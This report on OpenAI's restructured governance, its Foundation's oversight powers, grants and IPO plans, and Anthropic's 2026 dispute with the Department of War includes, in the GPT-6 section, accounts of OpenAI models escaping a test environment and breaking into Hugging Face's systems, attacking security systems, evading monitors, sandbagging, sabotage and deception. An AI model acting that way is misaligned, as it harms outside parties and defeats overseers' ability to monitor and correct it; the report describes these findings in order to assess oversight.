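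The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require "mitigation measures", up to halting a release, even when a model's risks fall within the thresholds that would otherwise permit release.

The committee belongs to the Foundation, so it has no automatic authority over the products of OpenAI Group, which is a separate corporation. The Foundation and OpenAI Group therefore agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Bonta's office is entitled to a copy, but OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 resolution in which the charity's board set out the committee's authority.

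Outsiders therefore don't know how many members must agree to halt a release, or whether every major model needs the committee's approval in advance. Bonta and Jennings also did not say whether the committee can stop OpenAI from training a model or using it internally, which matters because a model can cause harm before the company sells it.

The committee's members are part-time directors, so they depend on other people to study the models. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation reasonable access to its staff, research and models without charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. This is a strong formal right, but someone at the Foundation has to ask for the help.

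### Conditions on the two boards

Within a year of the restructuring, a second Foundation director had to join Kolter in serving only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI said that this director, too, would observe OpenAI Group's meetings without a vote. The Foundation's board then had eight members, so the other six could still outvote these two.

Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in the duties they owe to each organization. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so the business helps teach these directors when to put the charity first.

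A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides whether a director has such a relationship. Not For Private Gain argued that some of the directors OpenAI called independent had outside business ties to the company that could bias them.

### What the attorneys general learn

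Senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these changes:

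- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's certificate
- an amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the rights of the Class N shares
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California

The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. A notice that leaves out required information does not count as filed, so OpenAI cannot use up the 21 days with a vague notice. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that Jennings also secured advance notice of significant governance changes.

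Notice does not give either attorney general a veto, so one who opposed a proposed change would have to persuade the Foundation to drop it or ask a court to block it.

### What could change, and who can enforce the terms

The California memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing. But a future attorney general could agree to end it, and many of the powers it protects depend on choices by the Foundation's board.

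| Term | How it could end or weaken | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation gives up its Class N shares or approves a change to the certificate | The Foundation and the attorneys general |
| Only the mission counts on safety and security | The Foundation approves a change to the certificate | The Foundation and the attorneys general |
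| The committee can halt a release | The Foundation changes the committee's authority or its contract with OpenAI Group | The Foundation and the attorneys general |
| Two directors serve only on the Foundation's board | An attorney general agrees to drop the condition | The attorneys general |
| OpenAI Group reports publicly, and its leaders meet officials | An attorney general agrees to drop the condition | The attorneys general |

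Several promises are also narrower than they appear. The Foundation told Bonta that its own mission would remain the same "as of the Recapitalization", which does not clearly rule out a later change. Its promise to keep both headquarters in California is subject to the directors' legal duties. The Foundation must tell the attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period.

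OpenAI's Charter has a similar weakness. OpenAI Group must publish it and treat it as the principles for carrying out the mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But the certificate omits the Charter's promise to stop competing with another developer and help it in some circumstances. Not For Private Gain concluded that the promise would legally bind the company only if the certificate included it.

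California's attorney general can sue over the memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court. Only the attorney general and the Foundation are parties to it, so the attorney general would probably have to sue the Foundation over anything OpenAI Group did. Both attorneys general also keep their ordinary powers over charities. They could go to court if the Foundation's directors appointed people who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

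Members of the public have no right to enforce any of this. Shareholders with at least 2% of OpenAI Group could sue over how its directors balance their duties, but few investors would sue to make the company earn less. The Foundation owns enough stock to bring such a case, though replacing the directors would be easier.

### Microsoft's rights

Microsoft cannot appoint a director. Its influence comes from its stock, its cloud computing business and its contract with OpenAI, which the two companies revised in October 2025 and April 2026.

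The October 2025 terms dropped the idea that the charity could keep AGI out of investors' hands. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, subject to safety guardrails, according to PPC Land. Its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if an independent panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI's board could no longer cut off Microsoft by declaring on its own that the company had reached AGI.

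OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly about 20%, until the panel verified AGI. It promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

Under the April 2026 revision, Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products, which runs until 2032, but lost its exclusive rights. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider. It will pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue until 2030, regardless of its progress toward AGI, up to a total that Particle News put at $38 billion. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

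These changes made OpenAI less dependent on one supplier. Amazon had already planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and supply it with computing power, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). A future board would find it easier to move work elsewhere if Microsoft opposed a decision, as it did in November 2023, although Microsoft still has its licence.

Microsoft also has much more to lose from a long halt than it did in 2023. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of its total. It is unclear whether Microsoft could use its licence to offer a model that the Foundation's committee had halted.

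### Stopping a legal and profitable release

Suppose OpenAI Group is about to release a model that breaks no law and should earn billions of dollars. One of its directors believes criminals could use the model to attack hospitals' computers. The decision could then pass through several hands:

1. OpenAI's managers decide first. They apply the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on when a model is safe to release, and conclude that this one is.
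2. The director asks OpenAI Group's board to stop the release. The objection concerns security, so the board may consider only the mission and must ignore the billions. A majority could order the company to wait, but one director cannot.
3. The director takes the matter to the Safety and Security Committee, which need not wait for the board. It can halt the release even if the managers and the board want to go ahead.
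4. If the committee refuses, the director can appeal to the rest of the Foundation's board. It could appoint new directors to OpenAI Group who would stop the release, but by then the model might already be public.
5. The director could finally alert the attorneys general. They cannot halt the release themselves, and would have to persuade a court that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duties.

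The committee is by far the fastest of these routes for a director who has lost the argument at OpenAI Group. Kolter testified at the 2026 trial that it had formally asked for delays twice.

If the committee halted the model, investors could do little about it. They can vote to remove some of OpenAI Group's directors, but the committee's members hold their positions at the Foundation. Pressure is more likely to come from the Foundation's board, which includes Altman and could reduce the committee's authority after notifying California's attorney general.

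The outcome might be different if the director feared that the model would put millions of people out of work. That is probably not a safety or security issue, so the board could weigh the expected profits, and the committee might have no say. The director would need to persuade a majority of OpenAI Group's board, or persuade the Foundation to replace the board. Because safety and security are not defined, the outcome could depend on how people classify the objection.

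### The campaign's verdict and OpenAI's case

In November 2025 the campaign Not For Private Gain called these terms a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first plan, but "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". The first plan would have given the attorneys general almost no authority over the business. The campaign considered the committee's right to approve safety and security decisions the most important change.

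Its comparison with the 2019 structure was less favourable, because under that structure the mission came ahead of profit in every decision. The charity also lost its special role in governing AGI. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The campaign acknowledged that keeping this promise might have been difficult for a company that wanted to sell shares to the public.

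It was less sure that the attorneys general had lost influence. Their authority over the business is narrower than before, but they now have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings where they can ask about them. Under the old structure they could have supervised OpenAI more closely, but nothing required them to do so regularly.

The campaign's greatest doubt was about the Foundation's power to appoint directors. If people on both boards are loyal mainly to the business, they will not replace themselves for neglecting the charity. The power would then mostly protect them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. This is a serious weakness, although the Class N shares would still be valuable if more independent people joined the Foundation's board later.

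OpenAI argues that the new structure lets the mission and the business succeed together, because ordinary stock helps it raise money and attract staff, while the Foundation gains resources for its charitable work as the company grows. It points out that the charity's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. It calls the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

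The financial argument is reasonable, since the Foundation can already spend money from its shares. OpenAI can also say that its charity appoints all of its directors, while Anthropic's Trust elects only a majority of Anthropic's.

OpenAI's defence of having nearly the same people on both boards is weaker. It says this avoids "fragmented governance", which would be an advantage if the Foundation only had to support the company, but the Foundation must sometimes overrule the company, and separate directors would find that easier. The attorneys general accepted only part of the overlap, requiring a second director to leave OpenAI Group's board within a year.

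## October 2025 to December 2026: how the OpenAI Foundation has used its control

The attorneys general gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to find a second director who would not also sit on OpenAI Group's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation met this condition by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Because he was a new director, nobody who served on both boards had to give up a seat.

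According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. The exceptions are Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation is not known to have removed a director of OpenAI Group since the restructuring, so the evidence of how it uses its control comes mostly from its appointments, its grants and OpenAI's decisions about its models.

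### Who sits on the two boards

The nine include Sam Altman; Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards; and Adam D'Angelo, the only remaining director of the four who dismissed Altman in 2023. The chief executives of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO* (Dina, 2026) connected their appointments with a possible stock market listing in 2027.

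The overlap has hardly changed. It was seven of eight directors at the end of 2025, nine of ten after July 2026, and nine of eleven after Christiano joined.

If all of OpenAI Group's directors also sit on the Foundation's board, OpenAI Group's board now has nine members, eight of whom are not employees. Dismissing Altman takes two-thirds of those eight, or six votes, up from four at the end of 2025. The Foundation could instead replace OpenAI Group's directors, presumably by a majority of its own board, which is also six votes. To do that, Kolter and Christiano would need the support of four of the nine people who sit on both boards, and those four would be voting to overrule a board they belong to.

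In May 2026, the critics wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the structure "does not have sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". Ellen Aprill, a scholar of charity law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protected the charity better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have. But she worried about directors who serve on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

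A company that wanted a quiet board would probably not have chosen Christiano. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he also joined its Safety and Security Committee and can observe OpenAI Group's board meetings without voting.

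Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. According to the Foundation, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His appointment gives the Foundation's committee a director who can read the technical evidence himself, but it prevents the government from using him for some of the work he knows best.

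The *Report Card* suggests that the appointment was a public relations move, since it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices. The timing is consistent with that, but whether Christiano will oppose the company when he thinks it is wrong matters more than the motive for appointing him. Taylor said Christiano's technical judgment would strengthen the committee's work, and the Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. Two independent voices among eleven can raise objections the others might not think of, but they cannot win a vote alone.

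### Who approves a release

OpenAI's managers normally decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reported that Altman, or someone designated in his place, then makes the final decision. The Foundation's committee can halt a release even after managers have approved it.

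The committee had four members in November 2025. In an interview published that month by Fortune (2025), Kolter said its work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues" that come with widely used AI, not just "existential concerns". The article gave the example of a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. Kolter's reading matters because OpenAI Group's certificate does not define "safety and security", but his successor as chair could read the phrase more narrowly.

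At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked for delays twice. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. Both requests came before OpenAI's decisions about the GPT-6 models that summer. One or both may predate the restructuring, because the committee has existed since 2024.

### What happened with the GPT-6 models

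In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to make its systems more secure, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

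GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI was about to release, had not been involved. But on 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

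OpenAI released Astra two days later, and the evidence on its safety was mixed. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of trials when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

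OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When researchers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI added that its findings came largely from tests in which researchers had asked for the bad behaviour. Reasonable people could have disagreed about whether to release the model, so the release was the sort of decision the committee exists to review.

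OpenAI did not mention the committee in either announcement. Christiano joined it six days after the release, too late to take part in that decision.

A second test came at the end of the month. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but decided not to because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. The company's own researchers raised the concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (2026).

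These decisions count in OpenAI's favour, because it gave up or postponed revenue while competitors were releasing their own models. They are much weaker evidence about the Foundation, because outsiders cannot tell whether the committee asked for the delays in private, the managers expected it to object and acted first, or the managers made every decision without it.

The committee has its power so that it can stop managers from releasing a model, but no such refusal is publicly known. The attorneys general did not make clear whether the committee can also stop OpenAI from training a model, so the managers may have been the only people with clear authority to order the pauses in training.

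Jackson welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but thought a private company should not make it. A stronger committee would only partly meet that objection. Unlike the managers of an ordinary company, its members have a legal duty to the charity's mission, but the public did not choose them and cannot replace them.

The *Report Card* also doubts that the committee has enough help. It lists four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved in roughly two years, the last, Preparedness, shortly before the Hugging Face incident. A team's work can continue after the team is closed, and OpenAI clearly still had people testing models in September. But the committee relies on such researchers, and the memorandum requires the Foundation to give the committee proper staff and resources.

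The same critics point out that OpenAI dropped the word "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring. The wording matters somewhat more at OpenAI than it usually would, because directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety issues. Even so, a director could hardly argue that an unsafe model serves the mission of benefiting all of humanity.

### Directors' stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

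Evidence from Musk's lawsuit showed that some of OpenAI's leaders own parts of companies that do business with it. The *Report Card* lists three:

| Company | Its dealings with OpenAI | Who has an interest |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, which makes AI chips | A $20 billion contract, signed about two months after the memorandum | Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, own shares |
| Helion Energy, which is developing fusion power | Talks about selling electricity to OpenAI | Altman has a stake worth about $1.7 billion |
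| Sierra, an AI company | It is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners" | Taylor is its chief executive |

Altogether, Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that deal with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion.

This concerns the charity because it could lose money on a deal that benefits a director. Suppose OpenAI pays a supplier $1 billion more than it needs to. If the Foundation owns 22.5% of OpenAI Group, it bears about $225 million of the loss, while a director who owns 5% of the supplier gains about $50 million. The director benefits overall unless they lose more than that through their own stake in OpenAI.

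The stakes alone don't establish what the critics call "a pattern of self-dealing". Delaware law allows a company to do business with its directors' other companies, especially if directors without a stake know about the conflict and approve the deal. OpenAI may also have had good reasons to buy from Cerebras, since it needs enormous numbers of chips and few companies can make them. The charge depends on whether the people with stakes took part in the decisions and whether the prices were fair, and the critics don't establish either point.

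OpenAI had enough other directors to handle these conflicts properly. Nine people sit on both boards, and the six besides Altman, Taylor and D'Angelo could have reviewed the contracts, along with the directors who sit only on the Foundation's board. Those six would also be enough for the independent majority that the attorneys general require, even if Taylor and D'Angelo didn't count as independent. But Taylor chairs both boards and Altman runs the company, so they have a lot of influence over what the other directors see and discuss.

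The disclosures led a committee of the House of Representatives to investigate. Ten state attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares to the public, to examine Altman's dealings.

### What the Foundation owns and what it has given away

The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By the end of the year, it held assets worth about $167 billion, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). This made it the largest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

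Of that total, $140.2 billion was shares in OpenAI Group and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. These rights are warrants, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report. The $26.8 billion is therefore a valuation of the warrant whose terms OpenAI has kept secret. It adds about 19% to the value of the Foundation's shares, which makes the October 2025 exchange look better for the charity than the 26% stake alone does. But the warrant is hard to value because it pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold, and estimates depend on how likely one thinks such a rise is.

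The Foundation awarded only about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets it held at the end of the year. Nearly all of this went to 208 nonprofits in one $40.5 million round, for work such as AI literacy, technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans (Bloomberg, *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits*, 2025). Don Howard, who leads the James Irvine Foundation, a large Californian grant maker, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this was "an embarrassingly small amount of money".

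The comparison is a little unfair for 2025 because the Foundation received its new stake only at the end of October. It also could not fund grants with shares in a private company unless it found a buyer. It had given away much less before, about $7.6 million in 2024, according to OpenAI's tax filing for that year.

The amounts have since grown quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. It has also made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and "technical solutions to AI resilience", but has given no timetable. At the 2026 pace, it would take almost 17 years to approve $25 billion in grants.

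US law does not require the Foundation to give money away any faster, because despite its name it is legally a public charity, which has no minimum annual payout. Most large grant makers are "private foundations", which must pay out about 5% of their assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation, that would have been over $8 billion. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring.

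Reclassifying the Foundation as a private foundation would force it to spend, and might also force it to sell shares or give up its control of the company. US law generally stops a private foundation and its insiders from owning more than 20% of a business's voting stock. People who want the charity to restrain the company therefore have reason to be cautious about asking for reclassification.

Critics disagree about whether larger grants would help. Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity called the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program, whether they're spending $50 million or $50 billion". She objects to who controls the money. Others fear that grants will silence critics, and some called a $2 million programme of research into AI's harms "grantwashing".

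At least one example points the other way. The Foundation gave $450,000 to PICO California, a network of community and faith groups that belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that had petitioned California to block OpenAI's restructuring. PICO's director said the money came with no restrictions on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. One grant can't settle the matter, and a group might soften its criticism without anyone telling it to.

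EyesOnOpenAI has also pressed the Foundation to move some of its wealth into other investments, in case AI companies lose much of their value. This would protect the money for grants and give the directors less reason to care about OpenAI's share price when they judge a risky release. But by selling OpenAI shares, the Foundation would give up votes that help protect the directors it appoints.

### What other companies owned by charities can tell us

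Charities control few large American companies but many in northern Europe, especially Denmark. The best known of these charities is the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that critics of OpenAI contrast the OpenAI Foundation with the Novo Nordisk Foundation because the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year.

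The first half of that comparison is too generous. In late 2025 the Danish foundation disagreed with Novo Nordisk's board, most of the company's independent directors left, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company as well. Still, the dispute shows a foundation using its votes to replace a company's board over a disagreement. Replacing those directors would have been much harder if they had held most of the seats on the foundation's own board.

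*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), by the law professor Henry Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen, followed 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. It measured the "managerial distance" between each foundation and its company, which is small when the same people run both. Companies performed better financially when the distance was greater. Hansmann and Thomsen thought that foundation directors who are at a distance from the company come to see themselves as its owners, and so judge it more clearly.

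This weakens OpenAI's argument that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance", because Danish companies seem to have done better with more separation from their foundations. However, the study found only a correlation, and the foundations of successful companies may have been better able to afford separate directors and staff. The study also measured the companies' financial performance, while OpenAI's critics want separate directors to protect the mission, sometimes at the expense of profit. A director who stands back from the company may also be better at protecting the mission, but the study didn't test that.

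*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, examines what a charitable trust's control of the chocolate maker Hershey cost shareholders when the trust abandoned a sale in 2002. Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news that the trust might sell, and fell to $65 after it gave up. After adjusting for other influences on the price, the paper puts the rise at more than 25% and the fall at nearly 12%. It estimates that blocking the sale cost shareholders $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust itself.

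Investors thought Hershey was worth much more without the charity in charge. Klick and Sitkoff concluded that Pennsylvania's attorney general had harmed the charity he was supposed to protect, because it existed to support a school for poor children, which could have used the money.

That conclusion does not carry over easily to OpenAI, because control of a leading AI company bears directly on the OpenAI Foundation's purpose, while chocolate had little to do with the Hershey trust's. But Hershey gives a rough idea of how investors may view the Foundation's control when OpenAI sells shares to the public. If they expect the Foundation to put the mission first, they may pay less for the shares.

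### The planned share offering

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a share offering, and said it expected the news to leak. Anthropic had disclosed its own plans a week earlier. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not chosen a date and thought it "may be a while", because some things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company.

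In September Altman ruled out an OpenAI listing in 2026, citing work on safety and alignment, and said it was an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). His reason is plausible, since OpenAI was holding back training runs at the time and a listed company would have had to explain each delay to shareholders.

Money may also have played a part. In the same month, OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had lowered its targets to no more than $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The offering is now due in the first half of 2027. At the lower valuation, a 22.5% stake would still be worth about $280 billion.

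Orson Aguilar and Bracy, leaders of EyesOnOpenAI, which has more than 50 member organisations, wrote in July that OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public. They asked the SEC to pause the offering, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI had fully disclosed the risks in its structure and what they might cost investors. For example, the Foundation could halt a profitable model or sell a large block of shares. They also worried about SEC proposals to require less disclosure from the most valuable companies.

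The coalition is using an investor-protection argument to raise a concern it holds for other reasons. This makes sense because the SEC reviews what companies tell investors and does not judge whether a charity is serving humanity. The SEC could therefore accept a clear warning that the Foundation's directors have conflicts of interest, without requiring OpenAI to remove any of them.

Even so, disclosure could resolve several questions the attorneys general left open. Anthropic published its long-secret trust agreement when it applied to sell shares. OpenAI might similarly have to publish the warrant's terms and the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its authority over the business. OpenAI must make its filing public at least 15 days before it presents the offering to investors.

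## 2026: the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to change Anthropic's rules on how people may use Claude. The department was an Anthropic customer, but as part of the government it also had powers that no investor or ordinary buyer has.

### The contract and the two refused uses

US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of what followed. The Department of War cleared Anthropic for classified work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 military users had looser rules than other customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign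 intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means using weapons that kill without a person making the decision.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. If the department had violated the limits, Anthropic could probably have done little except complain or sue, and only if it found out.

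In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The department said Anthropic would first have to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

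Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to surveillance partly because AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not have satisfied him. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

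Two incidents made the department more suspicious. Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials that the officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about its use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to a court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as the data company Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department he did not object to that use.

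### The deadline and the ban

On 24 February Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called their concerns understandable, but said his other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might tamper with military systems. He would also stop it from working with other agencies and with anyone affiliated with the department. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that a company can hardly be both a threat to national security and essential to it.

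Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave some agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help them do so. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation on social media and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic.

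The department prepared its justification afterwards. Michael's four-page memo on the risks is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal. CGTN (2026) reported that no US company had publicly received this designation before.

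Eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, ordered an end to their use of Claude, most of them within hours of Trump's post. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Who decided to refuse

Amodei conducted the negotiations, attended the meeting with Hegseth and issued the refusal. Lin's account of these events mentions him and Heck, but not Anthropic's board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. There is no public sign that the board or the trustees voted on the refusal, though Amodei may well have consulted the directors in private, since so much money was at stake. The trustees had not yet elected a majority of the board.

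Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation probably made the refusal easier to defend to shareholders, but that status would have protected the directors equally if they had accepted the department's terms. The decision therefore depended on what the company's leaders believed and how much they were willing to lose.

### OpenAI's agreement with the department

OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff in a memo that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater", and that many of their public statements were "just straight up lies". The Information published the memo, and Lin's order quotes it. The memo is poor evidence of what the contract allows, because Amodei was writing about a competitor on the day the government banned his company.

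The phrase "safety layer" suggests that OpenAI relied at least partly on technical controls. These could protect people better than Anthropic's contractual limits, which Anthropic had no way to enforce. But they would do so only if OpenAI can keep the controls in place when the department objects.

The agreement also made it matter in practice what "safety and security" means in OpenAI Group's certificate, which does not define the phrase. The directors had to ignore the contract's revenue only if the phrase covers military work.

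Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

### Two statutes and two courts

The department had used two statutes, and only one court can hear challenges under the second. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
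|---|---|---|
| Year Congress passed it | 2010 | 2018 |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may, among other things, "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work |
| Warning to the company | The statute does not require one | The department must give one in advance unless the matter is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in northern California | The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) |

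Both statutes let the department exclude a supplier and stop its contractors from using that supplier's products in certain defence work. Hegseth's social media post went further, covering any business between Anthropic and a military contractor, even business unrelated to the military. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised this. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide whether the government can use that law to force a company to remove limits on its product.

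### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March. The government appealed a week later, but both sides asked the appeals court to wait for a decision in the D.C. case.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Her main finding was that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had complained about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in the memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. She did not accept this, because the department had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk.

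She also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. A response might have changed the outcome, because Anthropic could have disproved the main danger in Michael's memo, that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. During the lawsuit, the government dropped Michael's argument and said instead that it feared Anthropic would secretly "poison" a future model.

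Lin interpreted Section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, which did not cover a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms. The department had also broken its own rules, which required its intelligence office to assess the risk. Instead, Michael assessed it while he was negotiating with the company. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had no authority to issue his order. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another AI supplier.

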